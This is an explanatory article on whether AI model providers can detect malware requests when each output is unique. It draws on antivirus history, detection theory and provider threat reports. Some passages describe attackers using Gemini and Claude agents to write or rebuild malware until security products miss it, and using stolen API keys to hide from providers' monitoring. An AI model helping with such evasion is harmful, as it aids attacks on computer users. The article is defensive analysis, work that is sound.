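# Can model providers detect misuse when every malicious output is unique?

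## What does each defender see when a model writes malicious code?

A large language model is a program that writes text, including working computer code, in response to written instructions. Most people who use one don't have their own copy. They reach it through an app or programming interface from a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic that runs the model on its own servers. A few customers want malware, which is software that steals files, encrypts them for ransom or gives a stranger control of a machine. Providers forbid customers from using their models to make malware and try to catch those who do.

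Antivirus programs long relied on recognising files that somebody had already examined and catalogued. Virus writers attacked this method in the 1990s with viruses that changed their form in every copy. A language model varies its output without any such effort, because it builds an answer piece by piece, normally with some randomness in the choice of each piece. The same request sent twice therefore usually produces two different programs. If malicious outputs never repeat, a list of past outputs is nearly useless to the provider, which does have other evidence that an antivirus maker lacks.

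### How a request reaches a model

The simplest route is a chat app, in which a person types and reads the answer. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send text to the provider's servers and receive text back, often with nobody watching. A coding agent connects the model to tools that act on a computer. Anthropic defines agentic coding as the AI reading files, running commands and making changes by itself, whereas a chat assistant only returns text for the user to apply. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own coding agent, describes how the agent handles a failing software test. The agent runs the tests, reads the error, finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again, and each result goes back to the model before the next step.

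That loop matters for detection because the agent's software usually runs on the customer's machine, while the model runs elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, all prompts and model outputs travel over the network. So must any file contents and command results that the model needs for its next step. Customers can also run Claude Code sessions in the cloud, on virtual machines that Anthropic manages, where all outbound traffic passes through a proxy that keeps an audit log.

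A request is one message to the model, plus whatever the customer's software sends with it. A session is a series of requests that belong to one conversation or task. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that its API keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation again each time. A provider that inspects only the latest request can therefore still see the earlier part of that conversation. It can't see a separate conversation that the same customer had yesterday unless it kept a record and looks it up.

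An account is the provider's ongoing record of a customer, with a name or email address, a means of payment and a history of use. An API key is a secret string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, every response from the Claude API includes one identifier for the request and another for the organisation whose key was used. Some keys are tied to a named person and others to an automated service. Anthropic's *Authentication* also describes an older type that is tied to a shared workspace and not to any particular person or service. A key of any type proves only that the sender has the secret, so anyone who copies it can send requests in the owner's name.

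One account can also carry requests from thousands of people, because a company that builds an app on a model sends all its users' requests under its own key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that such companies attach a "safety identifier", a scrambled username that stays the same for each end user, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person. OpenAI does not require the identifier. Customers can also reach Anthropic's models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On some of these services, such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company operates the service and so takes on the provider's role.

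### Five terms for judging a detector

- A signature is a fixed pattern by which a scanner recognises known malware. A file's hash is one: a short string computed from the contents, which comes out completely different if a single byte changes.
- An invariant is whatever stays the same across all variants. Every version of a ransomware program, however its author wrote it, has to leave the victim's files encrypted.
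- The detection rate is the share of malicious cases that a detector catches. A detector that flags 90 of 100 malicious requests has a detection rate of 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly flags. If it flags 100 of 10,000 honest requests, the rate is 1%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious before any detector comes into play. With 100 malicious requests in a million, it is 0.01%.

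These invented figures illustrate why the base rate belongs on the list. Over that million requests, the detector would catch 90 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be correct.

### From the request to the victim

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for a program that collects documents from an office computer and sends them to a remote server. They probably don't mention that the computer belongs to someone else. The provider has the request, the code the model wrote and the account that was used, but no reliable statement of purpose. The code doesn't reveal the purpose either, because a backup tool also collects and uploads documents.

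Then the code leaves the provider's servers. The customer can edit it, test it and combine it with parts that no model wrote. *The Infinite Mutation Engine* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026), a study of model-written malware, centers on this stage. Its attacker tests and changes code privately, and the defender sees only the finished product. The provider learns nothing more unless the customer comes back for help with a bug.

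When the program reaches an office computer, perhaps as an email attachment, antivirus software can examine the file and, if it runs, watch it open documents and contact an unfamiliar server. The antivirus maker can compare the findings with reports from the other machines it protects. It never sees the request to the model or the account that made it, and the file may contain no sign that a model was involved. The victim may notice only an odd attachment until the documents turn up somewhere else.

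So each defender has half of the evidence, and the case of HONESTCUE shows how much the missing half can matter. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 describes this experimental malware, which Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team for tracking attackers, first saw in September 2025. HONESTCUE contained a fixed request, which it sent to Google's Gemini model through the API. Gemini returned source code, and the malware ran that code to download another malicious program. The analysts judged that the request was not malicious in itself and that anyone who saw it without the malware would be unlikely to call it malicious. They could classify it because Google runs the model and also employs malware analysts, who had samples of HONESTCUE. A provider that only ran the model would have seen an ordinary-looking programming request.

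The provider's servers produced all the code returned to HONESTCUE, which ran it in memory and left no trace of it on the disk. An antivirus scanner that only reads files therefore had nothing to scan at that step.

Providers sometimes see more of an attack than usual. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 describes an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. PROMPTSPY, a program for spying on Android phones, revealed information about the victim instead. It sent Gemini a description of the victim's screen and received instructions on where to tap, according to the May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

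A model provider sees even more when the model runs as a coding agent, because the results of the agent's actions are sent back to the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation, labelled GTG-20006, whose operators had AI agents check whether security products were detecting their malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer did. An antivirus maker would see each rebuilt version as another unfamiliar file. Anthropic could observe the rebuilding, and its investigators identified more than 20 organisations that the operation had targeted.

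These accounts come from the providers and cover misuse that the providers caught. They show that a provider can sometimes see the victim or the attacker's equipment, but they give little indication of how often, and Anthropic describes its cases as notable and novel, not typical. Providers are probably getting this wider view more often, at least where the model behind the agent is hosted, because attackers are changing how they use models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2026 reports that they increasingly go beyond basic prompting and deploy autonomous systems of several agents.

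### Three meanings of "unique"

The claim that every malicious output is unique can mean three things, and they are not equally bad news for a defender.

In the weakest sense, an output is unique if its hash is new. Two programs that differ in one character have different hashes, so almost any second answer from a model is unique in this way. This defeats only lists of known hashes, and attackers could already do it without language models.

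A new code structure is a bigger change. The second program may divide the work differently, use other data structures or take the steps in another order, so that a scanner looking for a characteristic stretch of code from the first program does not find it. Hortea and colleagues found that repeated requests produce this kind of variety, though how much has to be measured.

A program's function is what it does, and asking for the same program again does not change it, because the request fixes the function. Someone who asks twice for a program that collects documents and sends them away gets two programs that do this, unless one does not work. The model may choose a different method, such as a different cipher, which changes some details of the program's behaviour but not the result the attacker wants. An attacker can ask for a different function, but that is a request for a different tool.

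One version of PROMPTFLUX, another experimental program in the November 2025 tracker, had instructions to send its own source code to Gemini every hour for rewriting. To keep the program working, every rewrite had to preserve the decoy it showed to victims, the logic for requesting the next rewrite, and the API key that gave it access to the model. Both defenders could use that key to detect the program, since an antivirus maker can find it in each copy of the file and the provider can find it in each request. Google's analysts found the program still in development and unable to compromise a machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google disabled the assets behind it.

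An unchanging function makes it easier for a defender to recognise what a program does, but not to know whether its owner consented to it. A backup tool, for example, has the same function as a program that steals documents.

### Where a provider can look

A provider can look for misuse in four places: the prompt, the output, the pattern of use and the account. Variation in the code affects them very differently.

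The prompt is the first thing a provider can check. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a check that can hold back a streamed answer, so that a request that fails produces no visible text. Varied answers don't affect a check on the prompt. Malware like HONESTCUE carries its request inside it, so the prompt may repeat word for word even when the answers differ. But a prompt may not reveal the user's intent. The November 2025 tracker also covers an attacker linked to China who presented questions about breaking into systems as part of a "capture-the-flag" contest, a legitimate competition in which security specialists attack practice targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the same questions from a real contestant would have been benign.

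Unique output makes misuse harder to detect only for a provider that compares new code with old. An output classifier, a model that reads generated code and scores whether it is prohibited, can in principle score the code by what it does instead of how it looks. But legitimate software, such as a backup tool, can do many of the same things as malware, and the classifier covers only the part of the program that this model wrote.

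A provider can see patterns of use when it judges many requests together. A single request to fix a program that a security product has blocked could come from an honest developer dealing with a false alarm. The GTG-20006 operation kept rebuilding its code after it was detected, and a provider can see that cycle only by connecting the requests. Unique outputs may even help the provider here, because a customer who needs a new version each time has to keep coming back.

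Changing the code does not change the account that requested it. OpenAI can block a single end user's safety identifier after a serious violation, and warns that repeated violations can lead to a whole organisation losing access. This works only as far as the account leads to the person responsible. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that tools that pool many accounts behind one gateway can hide individual traffic patterns, and a stolen API key points to its owner instead of the attacker. Anthropic found one politically motivated attacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, with the requests mixed in among those of the keys' legitimate owners.

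## Why did signatures fail against viruses that changed their form?

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The earliest viruses made exact copies, so one sample showed an analyst what every copy looked like. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how antivirus companies detected them. An analyst picked out a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that appeared in every copy of the virus and nowhere else, and added it to a list. The scanner then searched each program on the computer for every signature on the list, a method called string scanning.

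*Metamorphic Virus* (Konstantinou, 2008) reports that a 16-byte signature was usually enough to recognise a DOS-era virus without false alarms. Each byte can take 256 values, so a 16-byte sequence has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible forms and hardly ever appears by accident. An analyst had to study a virus only once, and the signature then caught every copy on every customer's machine. By November 1996 there were more than 10,000 DOS viruses, which is a manageable number if each needs one signature.

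### Encrypted viruses and the decryptor

Virus writers first responded with encryption. An encrypted virus scrambles its body with a different key in each copy, so the body looks different each time. A short program, the decryptor, unscrambles the body when the virus runs. The decryptor has to stay unscrambled because the computer runs it first, and in early encrypted viruses such as Cascade it was identical in every copy.

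So scanners searched for the decryptor. According to Nachenberg, most decryptors contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, which was usually enough, though shorter signatures raised the risk of false alarms. Different viruses could also share a decryptor, and a scanner that confused them might repair the infected file incorrectly. Antivirus makers therefore added a second check, called x-raying, in which the scanner tried to undo the encryption and looked for the known virus body underneath. This often worked because most virus writers used simple encryption.

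The next stage, oligomorphic viruses, carried a limited set of decryptors and changed which one they used from copy to copy. Whale, from 1990, had a few dozen, and Memorial, a later virus for Windows 95, could build 96. A scanner could in principle hold 96 signatures for one virus, but most antivirus makers preferred to decrypt the virus's body, which was still the same in every copy, and search that.

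Ször and Ferrie report in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that some products still missed some copies of Memorial. They blame incomplete analysis, since samples alone may not reveal every decryptor. If Memorial chose evenly among its 96 decryptors, an analyst would need about 500 samples on average to see them all. Every copy also contained the code that built the decryptors, so analysts could read that instead, which was quicker and more reliable.

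### Polymorphic viruses: 1260 and the Mutation Engine

In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote 1260, generally considered the first polymorphic virus. The trade journal Virus Bulletin (1990) published an analysis of it that March. Polymorphic malware still has a constant encrypted body but generates a new decryptor for each copy. 1260 did this by mixing useless instructions among the working ones and changing their order.

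According to Konstantinou, the longest byte sequence common to all programs infected with the 1260 virus is three bytes. *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, a history of the period, gives two bytes for the first viruses in the family and one for a later member. All of these sequences were too short for string scanning to work. In random data, even a given three-byte sequence occurs about once in every 17 million positions, so a scanner would find two or three false matches on a 40-megabyte disk. Scanner makers instead wrote algorithms that tested whether code had the form of any decryptor the virus could produce.

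The technique spread with the Mutation Engine, which a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released in 1991 or 1992. Someone who could write only an ordinary virus could attach this ready-made component to make it polymorphic. The decryptors it generated had only one byte in common, and the position of that byte varied.

Ször and Ferrie recount tests by the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some files infected with Mutation Engine viruses, occasionally as many as 10%. These misses mattered because the viruses kept copying themselves. If a computer's owner restored every flagged file from a backup, the virus would infect those files again, and some of the new copies would take forms the scanner misses. Those copies would stay, and eventually every file could be infected without the scanner reporting any. The same selection helps any attacker who can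 discard the versions that a scanner catches and keep the rest.

Antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each of the harder engines. Nachenberg describes these programs as laborious to write, slow to run and prone to false alarms, since a legitimate program can resemble one of the many possible decryptors. The virus's body was the better target because it had to appear in memory, unscrambled and identical in every copy, before the virus could do anything. Antivirus software could examine it there through emulation, which runs a suspect program in a simulated computer.

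The more complex engines could generate billions of billions of billions of decryptors, but their output often had regularities that the engine's author had overlooked. The number of possible decryptors was therefore a poor guide to how hard a virus was to detect. Ször and Ferrie note that a single pattern with wildcards (positions that can hold any byte) sometimes matched every copy.

### Metamorphic viruses: no fixed body

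Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole code in each copy, so there may be no constant body to find, even in memory. Ghost, an early example found in 2000, only shuffled its ten blocks of code. This allowed 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements, but search strings could still detect it because the blocks themselves stayed intact. Zperm, from the same year, changed its code throughout and never rebuilt a constant version anywhere, so Ször and Ferrie conclude that no search string could find it in a file or in memory.

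Simile, released in March 2002, took metamorphism furthest. In *Striking Similarities*, Perriot, Ferrie and Ször (2002) put its source code at about 14,000 lines, about 90% of which were for rewriting the virus. Earlier metamorphic viruses mostly grew as they added useless code. Simile could also remove such code, which made its size less useful for detecting it. The analysts found that its variants had become hard to tell apart, even for people.

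Each new form of the virus still did the same things and left some of the same traces in the files it infected. Ször and Ferrie describe detection methods that use both. A scanner could check whether a file's structure had changed in a characteristic way, translate the code back into readable instructions and analyse those, or follow the instructions one by one in an emulator. All of these methods take more work than comparing bytes, for both the analyst and the computer.

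Simile caused only a minor outbreak. It was so complex that its author made mistakes, and Perriot and colleagues found that it accidentally destroyed some of the files it tried to infect. In 2008, Konstantinou knew of no real metamorphic virus that had circulated since. Few people could write a good mutation engine, and those who could spent weeks or months on it. That shortage of skill probably protected computer users as much as any scanner did. It is also the part of this history least likely to apply to language models, because an attacker can now ask a model for a rewrite instead of building an engine.

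An early Windows virus named Apparition carried its own source code, the readable text from which a program is built. When it found a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, it altered the text and rebuilt itself. Ször and Ferrie remark that changing source code is much simpler than changing a finished program. PROMPTFLUX worked on the same principle, except that Gemini rewrote its code, whereas Apparition added and deleted code at random.

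### Server-side polymorphism

Up to this point, the mutation engine had travelled inside the virus. Panda Security, an antivirus maker, explains that protection depended on this, because researchers had to decode the engine's logic before they could defend against the viruses it produced. Attackers then moved the engine to their own servers. In *Server-side polymorphism*, Cluley describes how the victim's computer downloads a freshly changed copy of the virus while the engine stays on the server. Researchers can collect the copies, but they can't read the engine's code.

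The Storm worm of 2007, which took over computers and used them mainly to send spam, is the best-documented early case. Schneier (2007), in *The Storm Worm*, reported that its code changed every 30 minutes or so. Mathur and Kapoor (2007), in *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables*, found a new file about every 15 minutes when they monitored the servers that distributed it. Mathur and Kapoor, who worked at the antivirus maker McAfee, also found that different parts changed at very different speeds:

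- The encryption key changed a few times an hour. This altered most of the bytes in the file and left the decryptor otherwise the same.
- The decryptor's code changed every couple of days.
- The method of decryption changed after anything from a week to more than a month.

A signature for the whole file was therefore useless within the hour, while one for the decryptor lasted a day or two. Detection based on the underlying code could last longer, though the attackers controlled the server and could change that code too. Mathur and Kapoor propose that a signature should at least cover everything the attackers' system generates automatically, so that a person has to intervene to defeat it. But they could not tell how much of Storm's variation was automatic.

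They also ran 60 samples, collected over about a month, through 26 scanners with the latest signatures, scanning each sample as soon as they had downloaded it. No product identified all the samples accurately. Most of the successful detections came from heuristics, which are rules that flag suspicious features without identifying a particular threat. These rules can look at a file's size or internal layout, but they cause more false alarms. Computerwoche's *RSA* reports a count of more than 40,000 distinct Storm variants, many of which had stopped circulating before a signature was ready. An analyst's work on one sample could no longer be relied on to block many later infections.

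To an antivirus maker, a hosted language model looks like another mutation engine on a remote server, except that the provider, not the attacker, owns the server. But even the provider can't decode the model's logic the way analysts decoded the Mutation Engine, because a model has no short list of rewriting rules to read.

### What the theory rules out

Computer scientists had already argued that perfect detection was impossible. Cohen (1984) gave a proof by contradiction in *Cure of Computer Viruses*.

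1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always finishes and correctly answers whether the program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs.
2. Write a new program that contains a copy of the detector and starts by running it on the new program itself.
3. If the detector answers "virus", the program stops and infects nothing. The program is then not a virus, and the detector was wrong.
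4. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects others, and the detector was wrong again.
5. Either answer is false, so no perfect detector exists.

In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur mention a small gap in the earlier proof, which Franz Steinparz noticed. If the detector itself infects files, the new program infects files just by running the detector, so the answer "virus" is correct. A more formal proof that Cohen published in 1989 instead uses Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Evans gives a version of this argument in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Any program can be prevented from changing real files and given an infection routine that runs once the original program has finished. The combination is a virus only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus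 detector could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

Cohen used the same kind of contradiction to show that no program can always tell whether two programs are equivalent versions of one virus. A defender therefore cannot rely on a program to always match new versions of a virus to old ones.

Cohen showed that every detector gets some program wrong, but his proof still allows each virus to have a perfect detector of its own. In 2000 David Chess and Steve White showed that some viruses have none. As Selçuk and colleagues explain it, Chess and White's virus exists in many forms, each containing a replaceable test. A form runs its test on itself and spreads only if the answer is "not infected". For any proposed detector, one possible form of the virus uses that detector as its test. If the detector flags this form, the form never spreads, so the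 alarm is false. If the detector does not flag it, the form spreads, and the detector has missed it. Every detector therefore gets some form of this virus wrong, even if the analysts who write the detector have a sample and understand it completely.

In 2003, Spinellis studied the more practical problem of detecting known viruses of limited length on a known type of computer, which is mostly what antivirus programs do. A correct method exists, but Spinellis proved that the problem is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Searching for a fixed signature is easy by comparison. A good algorithm can search a program of N bytes for a pattern of M bytes in at most N +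 M steps.

The proof starts from satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether any of the 2^N combinations of true and false values for a logical formula's N variables makes the whole formula true. Spinellis describes a virus that tries one combination per generation and carries a marker, which switches to "true" once a combination works and then stays there. The formula (x₀ or x₁) and not x₀ has four combinations, and the marker switches when the virus tries x₀ false and x₁ true. A detector is then given the program that would result if every combination had been tried and the marker read "true", and must decide whether that program descends from the original virus. The program descends from it if and only if the formula has a solution, so a detector that always answered correctly in polynomial time would also solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

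### Why most real cases are easier

All three proofs concern detectors that must never be wrong, a standard no antivirus product has to meet. Evans points out that the theorem allows a detector to be right nearly all the time. Spinellis notes that a detector could catch the virus in the NP-completeness proof by ignoring the marker and flagging any program with the virus's general structure, which takes time proportional to the program's length. This would wrongly flag some programs that could not have descended from the original virus, but hardly anyone would have a legitimate program of that kind.

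The proofs that no method exists at all also assume a computer with unlimited memory. In *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, Bueno, Compton and colleagues showed that detecting programs that unpack hidden code and run it becomes solvable once memory is limited, and NP-complete once running time is limited. But even a
small memory has far too many possible states to check one by one. Evans calculates that 16 kilobytes can be in 2^131,072 different states.

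Tests on real malware are more encouraging. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool that Christodorescu and others built to recognise malicious behaviour in code, a problem that is unsolvable in general. The tool detected all 14 variants of the email worms Netsky and Bagle. It missed the seven variants of a third worm, Sober, because of a limitation in the prototype, not because of any theorem. In *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, Venkatachalam and Stamp responded to another NP-completeness result by detecting highly metamorphic viruses with hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences.

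The theorems also rely on a precise definition of a virus, but "malicious" has no precise definition. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which might be malware or an ad blocker that the owner chose to install. A provider may never encounter a self-contradicting virus, but it is likely to face this kind of ambiguity every day.

### What signatures are still for

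Later detection methods still used signatures. The emulating scanner that Nachenberg describes lets a virus decrypt itself, then searches memory for ordinary signatures. Because the scanner has access to the virus's whole body, it can also identify the exact strain, which helps with repairing the file. Even against Storm, a signature for the decryptor could catch hundreds of different files before it stopped working.

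Signatures are also still the easiest way to find anything that an attacker reuses unchanged. For example, HONESTCUE sends Gemini a fixed request, which an antivirus maker with a sample could search for in files and Google could search for in incoming prompts.

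## What did emulation, behavioural detection and reputation recover?

Antivirus makers kept their signatures but stopped relying only on a file's bytes. They used emulation to examine the code a virus unpacks when it runs, behavioural detection to examine what a program does, and reputation to judge a file by where it comes from and how many people have it. Each approach worked because it was based on a new invariant, something an attacker could not change as easily as the bytes. However, emulation and behavioural detection take computing time and require somebody to run the program. Reputation requires data on what millions of people download, and it puts anyone whose software is new at a disadvantage.

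### Letting the virus decrypt itself

By 1997 several antivirus companies were using emulation against polymorphic viruses, a method Nachenberg calls generic decryption. A scanner of this kind combines a simulated processor, an ordinary signature scanner and a control module that decides when to stop. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner loads the suspect program into a simulated computer, where the program can't damage the real one.
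2. The simulated processor carries out the program's instructions from the start. If a polymorphic virus has infected the program, these instructions soon lead to the decryptor, which unscrambles the virus's body in simulated memory.
3. At regular intervals the scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed, looking for signatures of known viruses.
4. The control module either lets the program continue or gives up and treats the file as clean.

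The form of the decryptor no longer mattered, since every copy still had to decrypt the same body. The strength of the encryption, which had limited x-raying, also mattered much less, because the virus did the decrypting. Nachenberg reports that an analyst could now add a new polymorphic virus to a scanner in minutes or hours instead of days or months.

The hard part was the control module, which had to decide when to stop emulating a program. It could not simply wait for the scanner to recognise a virus, because most files are clean and never produce a match. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no customer would wait that long. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast but would miss viruses whose decryptors begin with useless instructions. He compares the module's task to Turing's halting problem, since it must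 judge whether a program that has done nothing suspicious so far would eventually decrypt a virus. Antivirus makers had not agreed on how to design the module.

Nachenberg's patent for the antivirus maker Symantec, *Polymorphic virus detection module*, describes an early design that continued when it found instruction sequences common in decryptors and stopped when it found sequences rare in them. A rule that helped detect one virus could make the scanner miss another, so each change required retesting the scanner on all the viruses it already detected, and new viruses kept arriving.

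The patent proposes instead to rule out viruses by the instructions their mutation engines don't use. The processors of the time had 256 basic types of instruction, and a typical engine used far fewer in the decryptors it generated. The module starts with a list of all known polymorphic viruses. Each time the program runs an instruction, the module crosses off every virus whose engine never uses that instruction. If the list becomes empty, either the program is clean or a decryptor has finished and the virus's body has started to run. A search of the changed memory shows which. The file's type and size can rule out some viruses before emulation starts. The method saves a great deal of time, but only for engines that an analyst has already studied.

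Emulation also misses some viruses for reasons that a better stopping rule can't fix. A simulated processor is never a perfect copy of every real one, so a virus may work on some customers' machines and fail in the scanner. Nachenberg considered emulating each file on about 20 types of processor and concluded that this would make the product unusably slow. Some programs also behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. And generic decryption can't find a metamorphic virus that has no constant body to search for. An emulator can still record what such a virus does, and behavioural detection starts from that record.

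### Learning what normal looks like

Most of what a program does to a computer goes through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Malware can rearrange its own code freely, but it still needs system calls to do these things.

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes a method that uses system calls to detect attacks without a description of any attack in advance. The idea came from the immune system, which can react to foreign particles that are new to it because it can tell them from the body's own cells. The method records the order in which a program makes system calls when running normally, then looks for departures from that record. It covers only privileged programs, which can do the most damage and have a fairly narrow range of normal behaviour.

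In the paper's example, a program makes eight calls, and the record lists the calls that come one, two and three places after each one. The first five calls each have three such successors, the sixth has two and the seventh has one, so there are 18 pairs to check. In general, a run of L calls with a lookahead of k gives k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Changing the fourth call affects six pairs. Two of the new pairs also occur elsewhere in the normal record, so four mismatches remain, or 22% of the 18. A working system would raise an alarm when the percentage of mismatches exceeded a chosen threshold.

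The main test used sendmail, a Unix program that delivers email. Forrest and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover its normal range, including very long messages, encrypted ones and mail that bounced. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries in the record. They estimated that this was about one in two million of the patterns that Unix system calls could form, though sendmail could never have produced most of those. When they compared other common programs with sendmail's record, about 5% to 32% of each program's sequences were abnormal. The method also detected several common intrusions through sendmail and the printing program lpr.

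This method relies on the legitimate program's behaviour staying the same, so it can detect a completely new attack. But somebody has to establish what is normal for each program, which depends on its version, its settings and how people use it. A software update can suddenly change what is normal. If the record of normal behaviour is too narrow, legitimate activity sets off alarms, and if it is too broad, attacks go undetected.

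Forrest and colleagues also expected difficulty detecting an intruder who poses as a user after obtaining their password, because the programs run normally even though the wrong person is giving the instructions. A model provider faces the same difficulty when someone uses a stolen API key.

### Matching meaning instead of form

A detector can also work out what code would do without waiting for it to act. Adding two to a number and adding one to it twice are different instructions with the same effect, so a signature for the first would miss the second. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) argues that the basic weakness of pattern matching is that it ignores what instructions mean. Its algorithm looks for malicious traits in the code's effects. The paper reports that the algorithm withstands the common ways of disguising code and adds relatively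 little running time.

This tool caught every Netsky and Bagle variant but missed Sober. Its description of a malicious trait can cover many versions of a program, including unseen ones, which defenders need if a language model writes the code differently each time. But somebody must first decide which traits count as malicious, and malicious actions can closely resemble normal ones.

### How long a sandbox has to watch

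A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a defender runs a suspect program and records what it does. Security companies receive hundreds of thousands of suspicious files a day, so they can't watch each one for long. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) found that academic studies had run programs for anywhere from 30 seconds to an hour and rarely justified the choice.

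To see what companies do, researchers wrote a harmless program that sent a message to their own server every ten seconds. They submitted it to several online sandboxes and to VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files with antivirus companies. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it, typically for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes.

They then ran 100,000 Windows programs for up to 15 minutes each. About 86,000 were malicious, all of them new to VirusTotal on the day of the test. The sandbox recorded the system calls and every distinct block of code that ran. Of the programs that ran properly, more than half finished within a minute and 81% within ten.

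The programs kept making new system calls for as long as they ran, but mostly from code that had already run. Ransomware that encrypts one file after another, for example, makes thousands of calls without running any new code. In the first minute, the programs ran 97% of all the code they executed in 15 minutes, and in the first three minutes they ran 99%. Programs that lasted the full 15 minutes still ran over 90% in the first minute.

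Watching for longer did not help a machine-learning classifier either. Küchler and colleagues measured its accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.968 with data from the first minute, 0.910 with data from the second minute alone and 0.966 with data from the first ten minutes. They recommend two minutes for most purposes, adjusted for how much the sandbox slows programs down. *The rhythm of execution*, a later study of the same question, puts the probability of obtaining new information after three minutes at 0.092.

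Two minutes is enough to classify most programs, but it doesn't show everything they can do. A single run typically used only 10% to 40% of a program's code. Blackmoon, a family of malware that steals banking details, looked for particular programs to attack and stopped when the sandbox didn't have them. Küchler and colleagues also cite an experiment that ran malware for an hour, in which the first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the network addresses it contacted.

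All these percentages leave out programs that did almost nothing in the sandbox, about a tenth of the total. Some were broken or lacked a file they needed, and others had probably detected the sandbox. Nobody seems to know how common such detection is. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2014 Symantec experiment in which 18% of samples would not run in a virtual machine. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues) cites 40% to 80% for malware that evades sandboxes. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

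### From the sandbox to real computers

Antivirus software on a customer's machine usually can't wait for a sandbox, so it has to judge a program by what it does while running on that machine. Kaya and colleagues tested whether published detectors could do this. They took three machine-learning methods that had detected about 95% of malware in sandbox tests, at a false positive rate of 1%. They applied these to about a million recordings of 26,000 programs running on real computers, which an antivirus maker had collected.

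| Detector trained on | Detector tested on | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox recordings | Sandbox recordings | about 95% |
| Sandbox recordings | Real computers | about 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% |

The malware in this collection had already got past the antivirus maker's other defences, so the lower figures apply to the cases left after signatures and similar checks have removed the easy ones, not to malware in general. A behavioural detector faces the same kind of cases in practice because it runs last. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of programs in a sandbox test to reflect this, the detection rate fell from 95% to about 60%, even though the programs were still running in a sandbox.

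Most of the remaining drop seems to come from the move from sandboxes to real machines. The same program can behave quite differently on two people's computers, while related programs look much alike in a sandbox. Malware that detects a sandbox also often stops early and leaves a short recording, so the detectors learned to treat short recordings as malicious, a pattern that did not hold on real machines. Training methods designed to correct for these problems raised the detection rates only to 22% and 52%.

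These results also cast doubt on how well the classifier scores from Küchler and colleagues would carry over, since those scores also come from a sandbox. A program's behaviour is harder to change than its bytes, but the behaviour a defender sees depends on where the program runs, and a model provider often doesn't see it run at all.

### Judging a file by the company it keeps

A reputation system can classify a file without opening it. Google built one, called CAMP, into Chrome to check programs downloaded to Windows computers. *CAMP* (Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system worked during six months of 2012, when about 200 million people used it.

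The browser first compared each download with a list of known malicious addresses, then with lists of trusted websites and publishers. These checks and some simple rules let the browser judge about 70% of downloads without contacting Google. For the rest, it sent Google a description of the download but not the file itself. The description included the web addresses that led to the file, the server's IP address, the file's size and hash, and any digital signature. A digital signature is cryptographic proof of who published a file and is unrelated to the signatures in a virus scanner.

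Google's servers kept running counts for each of these features. If an IP address had supplied ten downloads and six were malicious, its record was six out of ten. CAMP compared these counts with fixed thresholds and could use counts covering anywhere from a day to about three months. It also kept counts for neighbouring IP addresses, so a server that had just moved to a nearby address did not start with a clean record.

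No single rule caught enough malware on its own. When Abu Rajab and colleagues set the threshold so that more than 95% of a rule's alarms were correct, the rules about websites caught less than 20% of the malware, and those about IP addresses caught less than 15%. Together the rules caught about 70%. A larger machine-learning model might have caught more, but Google's engineers wanted rules that a person could read when a publisher complained about a false alarm.

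CAMP's false positive rate was about 1% for most of the period and rose to about 2% on three occasions. CAMP received eight to ten million requests a day, nearly all for legitimate files, so a 1% rate would mean 80,000 to 100,000 mistaken warnings a day. It flagged 200,000 to 300,000 downloads a day, which suggests that roughly a third of the warnings were wrong. The true share was probably lower, because the system used to check CAMP's verdicts missed some malware, so some correct warnings were counted as mistakes. The paper's headline accuracy of nearly 99% is weak evidence that CAMP detected malware well, since a system that never warned anyone would also score very high.

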